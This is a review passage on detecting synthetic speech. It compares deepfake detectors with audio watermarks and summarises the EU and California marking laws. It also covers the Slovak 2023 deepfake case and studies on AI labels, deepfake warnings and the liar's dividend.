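Keeping a watermark secure also makes it harder for the public to check for it. San Roman and colleagues recommend keeping the decoder's weights secret, because attackers who have them can defeat the mark much more easily. Members of the public would then have to send recordings to the company that runs the decoder, or to somebody it trusts.

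### Detectors and watermarks on the same recordings

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech*. They tested the released AASIST and SSL-AASIST against two watermarking systems, AudioSeal and Timbre, which they trained on the ASVspoof 2019 data. Timbre puts its mark in the spectrogram and repeats it in every short frame.

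To get an EER for a watermark, they marked the real speech with one 16-bit message and the fakes with the opposite one. The decoder gives each bit a score, with higher scores favouring a 1. They combined the scores as follows:

- score = average over the bits of (bit score) × (q for the real message − q for the fake message), where q is 1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0

Suppose the messages have only two bits, 10 for real speech and 01 for fake speech, and the decoder's scores are 3 and −2. The result is (3 × 2 + (−2) × (−2)) ÷ 2 = 5, which favours real speech.

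The table shows some of the EERs on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data. The last row covers all 17 kinds of processing in the study.

| Processing | AASIST | SSL-AASIST | Timbre | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 0.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Background noise | 17.84% | 1.73% | 1.31% | 2.91% |
| Room echo | 35.49% | 4.41% | 0.00% | 57.08% |
| Opus, a codec for internet calls | 36.27% | 27.55% | 17.35% | 47.38% |
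| DAC, a neural codec | 1.66% | 0.27% | 0.01% | 97.40% |
| Average with processing | 23.77% | 12.41% | 8.87% | 24.29% |

Both watermarks gave perfect results on unprocessed clips, including clips from generators that were not in the training data. Every fake in the test carried a mark, so this result shows only that the decoders could read the marks. It doesn't show how many fakes outside the laboratory would have one. It also doesn't show how much real speech would have one, and most people record speech without any mark.

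Once the audio was processed, the results depended more on which watermark was used than on whether a watermark or a detector was used. Timbre had the lowest average EER, while AudioSeal did slightly worse than plain AASIST. AudioSeal's EER of 97.40% with DAC means that nearly every message was decoded as its opposite after the codec was applied. The released AudioSeal may do better, since Wu and colleagues trained their version on far less speech and scored its message bits rather than its separate output for whether a watermark is present.

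The methods also failed under different conditions. DAC ruined AudioSeal's marks but hardly affected AASIST, while room echo ruined AASIST's detection but hardly affected Timbre's marks. This is a good reason to use both, since one may catch what the other misses, but doing so also raises more false alarms. If each has a false alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, flagging every clip that either one reports gives a rate of about 2%.

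### Generators that help the detector

Juvela and Wang (2024), in *Collaborative Watermarking for Adversarial Speech Synthesis*, came up with a method in between. They trained a HiFi-GAN vocoder together with a standard ASVspoof detector, and rewarded the vocoder for making its output easy to recognise. The detector's loss was:

- loss = average of (score of real speech − 1)² + (score of synthetic speech)²

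Ordinary training uses the detector's loss to update only the detector, but collaborative training uses it to update the vocoder too. The vocoder therefore learns to add a watermark that carries no message but helps the detector recognize the speech as synthetic, while the vocoder's other losses keep the speech natural.

On clean speech, collaboration cut the EER of RawNet2 from 0.34% to 0.12% and that of another detector, LFCC-LCNN, from 3.46% to 1.61%. Listeners' ratings showed no significant loss of quality. Collaboration did not help in every test, although the abstract calls the improvement consistent. When training included no altered audio, RawNet2's EER on speed-changed clips was 43.25% with collaboration and 17.86% without it. When training included noise and speed changes, collaboration cut the EER on noisy clips from 13.31% to 4.03%.

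Collaborative training can also help a detector that already exists. A RawNet2 trained earlier on ASVspoof data was close to chance on the ordinary vocoder, with an EER of 47.76%. Training the vocoder to make its speech easier for that RawNet2 to detect lowered the EER to 10.64%. A TTS developer could in principle do the same for detectors that banks already use, though these results cover only one vocoder.

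*FakeMark* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2025) tied the watermark to the generator's artefacts to identify which TTS system made a clip. The decoder was meant to use the artefacts if the watermark was damaged, and the watermark if the artefacts were unfamiliar. On clips from other datasets, two ordinary classifiers identified the right system only 7% and 12% of the time, even though their training data included the same types of system. Both versions of FakeMark identified the right system for every unprocessed clip, and for 79% and 84% of clips after various kinds of processing.

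Nearly all of that success came from the watermark. Without it, FakeMark's accuracy on the unprocessed clips was 5% to 6%. A retrained Timbre did about as well in many of the tests, so linking the watermark to artefacts may not add much on unfamiliar data. Ge and colleagues measured only how well FakeMark told synthetic systems apart, so their results don't show whether it can tell real speech from fake.

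Robust watermarks tend to reduce sound quality. On PESQ, a computed measure of speech quality where higher is better, AudioSeal scored 4.55, Timbre 2.97, and the two versions of FakeMark 3.79 and 2.83. AudioSeal was the least robust of the four, and the lower-scoring version of FakeMark was more robust than the other.

### Marks built to survive resynthesis

AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre add their watermarks to finished speech. A neural codec may discard these faint marks because they contribute nothing to how the speech sounds. Some designs from 2026 therefore add the mark during generation.

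Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, described one called Redwing, for systems that produce speech as codec tokens. A secret key assigns each moment a sign b, either 1 or −1, and the system changes the score of each possible token i before it picks one:

- new score = old score + δ × b × g(i)

Here δ is the strength of the mark and g(i) is a fixed value for each token. If two tokens are equally likely and have values of 1 and −1, a strength of 0.7 makes the first about four times as likely as the second when b is 1, and the reverse when b is −1. The decoder turns the recording back into tokens and checks whether their values correlate with the secret signs.

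This works because a codec usually replaces a token with one that sounds similar. It would fail if the replacements were random. Lee and colleagues counted the replacements in 20 hours of speech and gave nearly equal values to tokens that often replace each other, so the pattern remains even when the tokens change.

Each decoder's threshold let it flag at most 1% of unmarked clips before any processing. After eight passes through Mimi, the codec of the dialogue system Moshi, Redwing's decoder still detected 80.7% of marked clips, compared with 8.3% for an older token-based watermark. Redwing also worked with two TTS systems. After eight passes through each system's own codec, its decoder detected 84.7% of marked clips for CosyVoice3 and 99.8% for MOSS-TTS.

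Tests should also measure false alarms after processing. After eight passes through another codec, EnCodec, AudioSeal detected 82.3% of watermarked clips of Moshi's speech, close to Redwing's 85.0%, but it also flagged 75.3% of unmarked clips that had been through the same codec. After eight passes through Mimi, AudioSeal flagged 10.5% of unmarked clips and Redwing flagged 0.5%.

Redwing missed 116 clips on Moshi after the Mimi passes, 72 of them four seconds or shorter, because clips that short contain too few tokens. Redwing also fails after some simple edits that AudioSeal survives. Lee and colleagues suggest using both kinds of watermark, but they haven't tested how the two affect each other.

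*Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented THRIVE, which writes a 16-bit user number into a TTS model's internal values while the model generates speech. One decoder reads the waveform and another reads the spectrogram, and a small network chooses between them for each bit. THRIVE recovered 87.6% of the bits on average after resynthesis.

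That figure is the share of bits recovered, not the share of clips detected. A random guess gets at least 13 of 16 bits right about 1.1% of the time and at least 14 right about 0.2% of the time, so keeping false alarms below 1% requires at least 14 correct bits. After clips passed through a codec called FACodec, the version of THRIVE for Dots.tts recovered 84.2% of the bits but detected only 52.4% of the clips. The published detection rates match what the 14-bit rule would give if errors in different bits were independent, which may not be true of real recordings.

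| Processing | THRIVE on Qwen3-TTS, marks detected | THRIVE on Dots.tts, marks detected | Groot, marks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec | 74.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| FACodec | 30.9% | 52.4% | 99.7% |
| HiFi-GAN vocoder | 60.6% | 24.8% | 98.6% |
| Demucs noise removal | 99.4% | 76.9% | 100% |

All the rates are for a false alarm rate of 1%. Groot, a design from 2024, does better here because its message has 100 bits. A random guess rarely gets even 63 of them right, so a decoder can still recognise the mark when a quarter of the bits are wrong. But Groot's message is fixed during training, so a company can't give each user a different one without retraining the model. In the same tests, AudioSeal's detection rate was below 1% with the neural codecs and vocoders, but 100% after noise removal. None of these marks survives every kind of resynthesis reliably enough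 for a missing mark to count as evidence of real speech.

### When detectors learn the watermark

Watermarks can also interfere with detectors. Developers often train detectors on speech from popular generators, some of which watermark everything they produce. If the real speech in the training data has no watermarks, a detector can learn to recognise the watermark instead of signs of synthesis. The watermark is then an accidental cue, like the silences in ASVspoof 2019.

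Müller and Debus trained two AASIST detectors on ASVspoof 2019 after trimming the silence from both ends of each clip. The only difference was that one detector's fake training clips carried PerTh, the watermark the company Resemble AI builds into its Chatterbox generator. Müller also works for Resemble AI. The table gives average EERs over three runs.

| Marks in the test clips | Detector trained without marks | Detector trained with marked fakes |
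|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

A developer who tested only on marked fakes would see the first row as a great success. But the same detector missed 80% of unmarked fakes at its usual threshold, compared with 37% for the detector trained without marks. When only the real speech was marked, it flagged 58% of that speech as fake, compared with 0.3%.

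According to the paper's abstract, marking real speech raises the EER from 16% to 75%, but these numbers come from two different detectors. For the detector trained on marked fakes, marking the real speech raised the EER from 31.2% to 74.6%. The effect is still very large, and two other types of detector behaved the same way.

Commercial detectors can have this problem too. Müller and Debus sent 100 genuine English recordings to one such service, which flagged 4 as fake. It flagged 13 after they added PerTh marks and 7 with AudioSeal marks, though the second increase is too small to mean much in a sample of this size. The vendor confirmed that its training data contained a lot of speech with PerTh marks. The service still caught nearly all the fakes, marked or not, presumably because it had also learned real signs of synthesis. The main danger with this service is therefore that somebody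 could use a watermark to discredit a genuine recording.

As a simple remedy, Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on two copies of the data, one without marks and one with PerTh on every clip, real and fake. The EER on unmarked clips fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained without marks. On In-the-Wild, it fell from 27.4% to 17.4%. After retraining, adding the mark to real speech changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

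However, they tested this remedy only with the watermark used in training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* that unfamiliar marks increase errors even in detectors that have not learned to associate marks with fakes. They added marks to both real and fake clips from In-the-Wild and tested XLS-R-SLS. Its EER was 7.32% on the unmarked collection. With marks on 75% of the clips, it was 7.46% for AudioSeal, 8.18% for Timbre and 9.90% for WavMark. The detector has not learned to ignore the slight change that a mark makes to the sound.

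A mixture of nine watermarks raised the EER to 8.46%. Zhang and colleagues then adapted the detector to those watermarks by retraining only its middle layers and penalising changes in its decisions, which lowered the EER to 7.92%. But this training evidently didn't carry over to other watermarks. On a different set, the adapted detector had an EER of 14.78%, worse than the original detector's 13.41%.

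The safest arrangement is to train the detector to ignore watermarks and to report the watermark check separately. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) takes this approach and lists a watermark check beside the scores of several detectors. The check was a weak signal by itself, so it is used only to support the other evidence.

### What the law requires

Laws could increase the share of fakes that carry a mark. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but the Act doesn't prescribe a technique. Under the Act, this duty starts on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market may get a later deadline, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

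California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a second law, AB 853, moved the date to August 2, 2026. SB 942 requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. Providers must also offer the public a free tool to check for it, which partly solves the problem of access to decoders.

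Neither law makes the absence of a mark good evidence that speech is real. The EU duty applies to open-source systems too, but a developer who complies can't control copies that people run on their own computers. SB 942 doesn't cover small providers. From January 1, 2027, AB 853 also bars websites that host generative systems for download from knowingly offering ones that don't add the disclosures.

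From 2028, AB 853 also requires makers of new recording devices, including phones and voice recorders, to let users include a hidden disclosure in their recordings. Recordings of real speech could then carry evidence of their origin, as they did in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but only if users choose to include the disclosure and it survives until someone checks the recording.

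## Why detecting synthetic speech does not settle misinformation

Even a perfect detector would only separate real speech from synthetic speech, not accurate recordings from misleading ones. There are well-known cases of all four combinations:

| | Gives listeners an accurate idea | Misleads listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | Tapes of a US mayor insulting women and Black people (2017) | A short excerpt from a speech by Shirley Sherrod (2010) |
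| Synthetic speech | Imran Khan's speech from prison (2023) | A robocall in Joe Biden's voice (2024) |

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes how Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, called the tapes "phony, engineered" although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

Sherrod was an official at the US Department of Agriculture. A conservative publisher posted a clip of a speech in which she seemed to admit holding back help from a farmer because he was white. In the full speech, she went on to explain how she had helped him and what she had learned from it. The department forced her to resign, then apologised when the full recording came out.

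Detecting synthetic speech does not show whether it was meant to deceive. While Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison, his party played a speech in a clone of his voice at an online rally. The words came from notes he had sent to the party, and a caption disclosed that the voice was AI. In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, a robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell Democrats to save their votes for November.

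A listener can't tell the Fouts tapes from the Sherrod clip without the rest of the recording, or Khan's speech from the robocall without knowing whether the supposed speaker approved the words. Analyzing the sound can't provide either piece of information. Even with Khan's approval, the political claims in his speech may be false.

### A fake recording in the Slovak election

The robocall belongs to the cell of the table where detection should help most. So does a clip that circulated just before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. On the soundtrack, synthetic versions of their voices discussed buying votes in Roma settlements. IPI's *Fake Voices of Europe*, a case study from the International Press Institute, reconstructs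 what happened on 28 September:

| Time | Event | Time since the first known post |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | Somebody creates the video, according to its metadata | – |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts it on Telegram | 0 |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former MP, posts it on Facebook, where it finds its largest audience | 3 h |
| about 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová a link | 3 h 15 min |
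| 15:58 | Denník N posts a short statement that the video is a hoax | 3 h 53 min |
| 16:00 | The video spreads on TikTok and mailing lists | 3 h 55 min |
| 16:41 | The police warn of manipulated recordings about the election | 4 h 36 min |
| 21:51 | The news agency AFP publishes a longer analysis | 9 h 46 min |

Running a detector on the clip would have taken seconds, but people who forward a clip because it suits their politics have little reason to check it. AFP's fact-checkers, who work with Facebook's owner Meta, did examine it. According to ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023), they wrote that no tool could identify AI content with absolute certainty. They pointed instead to anomalies in the recording and unnatural voices, and several experts agreed.

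An automatic check on every upload could have flagged Marček's post at 15:05, which was 53 minutes before the newspaper's denial and almost seven hours before AFP's analysis, so a good detector would have saved useful time. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for Šimečka's party, told IPI that "the damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days." The first reactions to this clip took only hours, but it still spread.

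A verdict also has to reach the people who heard the clip. Facebook marked it as fake but did not delete it, and it stayed on Telegram. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of people heard it and that it also spread by chain email. Facebook's label could not help anyone who received it that way. An AFP fact-checker quoted by IPI thought it had spread on Facebook mainly through personal accounts. The timing made things worse, because Slovak law bars the media and politicians from discussing election matters in the last 48 hours of a campaign.

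Each detector verdict also covers only one clip. Another fake portrayed Šimečka as planning to raise the tax on beer, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 573* records a fake of the then president, Zuzana Čaputová, from a week before the vote.

Finally, people have to trust whoever announces the detector's verdict. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) cites surveys from before the election in which only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Many of these people would have given little weight to a police statement. Someone who already thought politicians bought votes could also accept that the clip was fake and still believe that they did.

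Robert Fico's pro-Russian party Smer won with 22.9% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%. De Nadal and Jančárik are rightly sceptical of the claim, made by some commentators, that this was the first election swung by a deepfake. The claim rested partly on Šimečka's lead in the exit polls, but those polls probably understated Fico's support because his supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Pro-Russian campaigns had also been running in Slovakia for more than a decade. Nobody knows how many votes the clip changed, so we can't tell how many a faster verdict would have saved.

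### What listeners can hear for themselves

Most people who heard the Slovak clip could judge it only by ear. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) used an online game to measure how well people do this, repeating a study from 2021. Players decide whether each clip is real or fake and then learn the answer. Half of the clips are real. The new study covers 1,768 players, 35,532 judgments and 138 TTS and VC systems, compared with 472 players and 13 systems in 2021.

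| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that players called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips that players called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Difference | 45.6 points | 35.3 points |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but increasingly distrust real speech. The claim about distrust is correct for players of the game, who now reject more than a third of the real clips.

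The first half is doubtful. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real clips, but they caught slightly fewer fakes. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the share of all clips that they called fake rose only from 50% to about 54%, while the gap between the first two rows of the table shrank by ten points. Most of the change therefore comes from players finding it harder to tell real and synthetic speech apart, as one would expect with better generators.

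The real clips may also have changed between 2021 and 2026. The 2021 fakes came from ASVspoof 2019, and if the real clips did too, they were clean studio speech. The real clips in 2026 came from LJ Speech, In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 5, and the last two contain many recordings from the web or from volunteers' homes. Players might well mistake a poor microphone for a sign of synthesis. The players were also self-selected, and a game in which half the clips are fake encourages suspicion.

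Some generators fooled people much more often than others. Players recognised 85.9% of the fakes from ASVspoof 5, but only 65.9% of those from language models that produce codec tokens and 61.3% of those from commercial services. Practice helped a little. Accuracy was 67.0% in a player's first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15.

A detector with wav2vec 2.0 features and an AASIST back end classified 94.5% of the same clips correctly. Its training data included unpublished recordings, so it is unclear how many of the 138 systems were new to it. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on clips from the codec-token language models, which was still much higher than the players' accuracy. Even an imperfect detector could be a real improvement for someone who would otherwise rely on their ears.

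Warning people about fakes is no substitute for detecting them. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched four authentic videos and one deepfake after being warned that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, and nearly half wrongly selected more than one video.

### What an "AI-generated" label changes

If a platform runs a detector, most users will see its result as a label on the post. Nearly all the experiments on such labels use images, text or video, so they are indirect evidence about speech. In these experiments, labels fairly consistently make people believe a post less, whether it is true or false.

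In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, either alone or with one of several labels. In two experiments, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A drop of 0.25 takes the average person to roughly the 40th percentile of belief among those who saw no label.

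The label's wording mattered. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while labeling the image as manipulated reduced it by 0.27. In the second, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34. Plain AI labels had little effect on whether people said they would share the post or otherwise engage with it. This matters for clips like the Slovak one, which spread because individuals kept sharing it.

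All the posts in these experiments were misleading, so any drop in belief counted as a success. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, also tested true headlines. Among 4,976 people in the US and UK, the label lowered perceived accuracy and willingness to share, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar drop for an article shown to a representative sample of UK adults.

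The experiment closest to the table at the start of this section is *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). Its 1,354 participants, from the US and EU, each judged 24 posts, with six for every combination of human-made or AI-generated image and true or false claim. One group saw no labels. A second group saw an "AI-generated" label on every AI image, and a third saw labels of which a third were wrong. Compared with the group without labels, the two groups with labels did as follows:

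| Image | Claim | Correct judgments with labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. They therefore did worse on true claims with labelled AI images, which are comparable to Khan's speech, and on false claims with real images, which are comparable to the Sherrod clip. For false claims with AI images, labels only slightly increased the share that participants correctly rejected, from 82.1% to 84.9%.

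The researchers also measured how well people separated true claims from false ones:

- d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a participant of typical caution, that means believing roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with labels. The harm was tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels certainly produced no overall gain. Even so, 75.7% of those who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

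The most worrying side effect of labelling is that unlabelled posts can seem more credible, which would include synthetic speech the detector missed and misleading real recordings. Researchers had already found this effect with warnings on disputed content. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works. The evidence for AI labels is mixed, however, since Altay and Gilardi did not find the effect for headlines.

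Labels may have no effect when a message doesn't depend on its source. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans short policy arguments and varied whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages still shifted their views by almost ten percentage points (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*). Being persuaded despite the label is not necessarily a mistake, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

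#### Warnings about fabricated confessions

A confession is different because if the person never said the words, the recording is no evidence of guilt. A viewer who accepts that it is fake should therefore ignore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people do. Participants watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe in one experiment and a fictional vegan influencer admit to eating meat in another. Actors recorded real versions of both videos, and some participants first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

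| Video | Official | Influencer |
|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake, with the warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real, with the same (wrong) warning | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Real, with noise over the confession | 10.4% | – |

For the official, the fake video raised the share from about 10% to 87%, and the warning brought it down to 47%, removing about half of the video's effect. Disbelief in the warning explains only part of the remaining effect. In an earlier experiment with the same official, 28 of the 52 warned participants who agreed that the video was a deepfake still relied on it to judge him guilty.

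Each of the conditions above had only 34 to 60 people. The official was also invented, so participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film. People might more easily dismiss a fake video of a real politician.

A larger experiment by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, supports the same conclusion. They had 1,250 people in the UK read about a hit-and-run accident, which was also fictional. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness blaming a local politician. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake, and its content therefore probably false, made viewers less likely to think the politician guilty, but they were still more likely to think so than people who had seen no video.

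*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Hameleers and colleagues of more than 3,000 people in the US and the Netherlands. The researchers made deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters and of the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants. Viewers found the videos much less believable than genuine ones but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, but a deepfake released two days before a vote could still affect it.

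### When politicians call real recordings fake

Fouts's response to the tapes is an example of what the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the *liar's dividend*. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake.

Schiff and colleagues tested whether this works in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two experiments others watched the video. They then saw either no response or a made-up statement in which the politician blamed misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, he or she accused political opponents of a smear.

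| Change in support, in standard deviations | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, "nobody can know" | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Text, "my opponents did it" | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video, "nobody can know" | no clear change | no clear change |
| Video, "my opponents did it" | no clear change | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician. A claim of misinformation cut this to between 32% and 34%. The claim mostly failed against video, so people who watched recordings still held politicians to account. None of the experiments used sound alone, which might be easier to dismiss than video because there is no face to recognise.

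The data are also at least four years old. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, ran a newer test in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, presented with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The false claim also made participants more likely to think the video was fake.

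This advantage is large partly because the false claim was compared with an apology, which admits that the politician was drunk at work and would hurt anyone's leadership rating. The researchers estimated that the belief that the video was fake accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22-point advantage, or about a sixth. Schiff and colleagues compared the false claim with silence, which is a fairer test of whether lying helps a politician.

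Here a detector could help by confirming that a recording is real. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's gains. But the fact-checker needs a firm answer, and Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* notes that experts have been unable to settle many disputes over recordings and that detectors have proved unreliable. False alarms are especially harmful here, because a politician who wants to discredit a genuine recording can try detectors until one flags it as fake, then publish that result. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with incorrect warnings suggest that some people would believe it.

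### When the deception is about who is speaking

Detection is much more useful against impersonation, where the false belief is about who is speaking. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) mentions criminals who used clones of executives' voices to authorise fraudulent transfers of more than $35 million. An employee who knew that the voice on the phone was synthetic would have had no reason to send the money.

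Detecting voice fraud also avoids most of the obstacles in the Slovak case. A company or bank can run the detector itself on every call, before anyone acts. The result needs to reach only one person, who wants to know the truth and has a reason to trust the company's own system, rather than an audience that has already heard the clip. The remaining obstacles are mostly technical, namely the detector's error rates on new generators and telephone audio.

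The New Hampshire robocall is similar, since its influence came from appearing to carry the president's authority. A warning on the phone's screen during the call could have removed most of that influence, while a correction on the evening news would have come too late for some voters and missed others.

Sharma and colleagues also mention a high school athletic director who used a voice clone to attribute racist remarks to the school's principal. In a case like this, proof that the recording was fake would clear the principal of having said the words, although the experiments on fabricated confessions suggest that some suspicion would linger. For the Sherrod clip, detection would not help, and could make things worse by certifying the excerpt as real.

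How much detecting synthetic speech helps against misinformation depends on how much misinformation uses it, and nobody seems to have measured that. Sharma and colleagues collected 569 incidents from public databases, 1,067 reports from people in the US and 2,221 Reddit discussions, and identified 82 separate risks. But they looked for harms from synthetic voices, so their collection can't show how common these are compared with lies in real voices or misleading excerpts.

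They also cite a finding that 17.2 of 37.9 hours of recordings of celebrities and politicians were deepfakes. Those hours match the In-the-Wild collection, whose creators deliberately gathered fakes to test detectors, so the figure does not measure how common fakes are online. To estimate how much misinformation detectors could counter, researchers would need a sample of misleading recordings that were not selected for their use of AI. They would then count how many would stop misleading listeners who knew the voice was synthetic.
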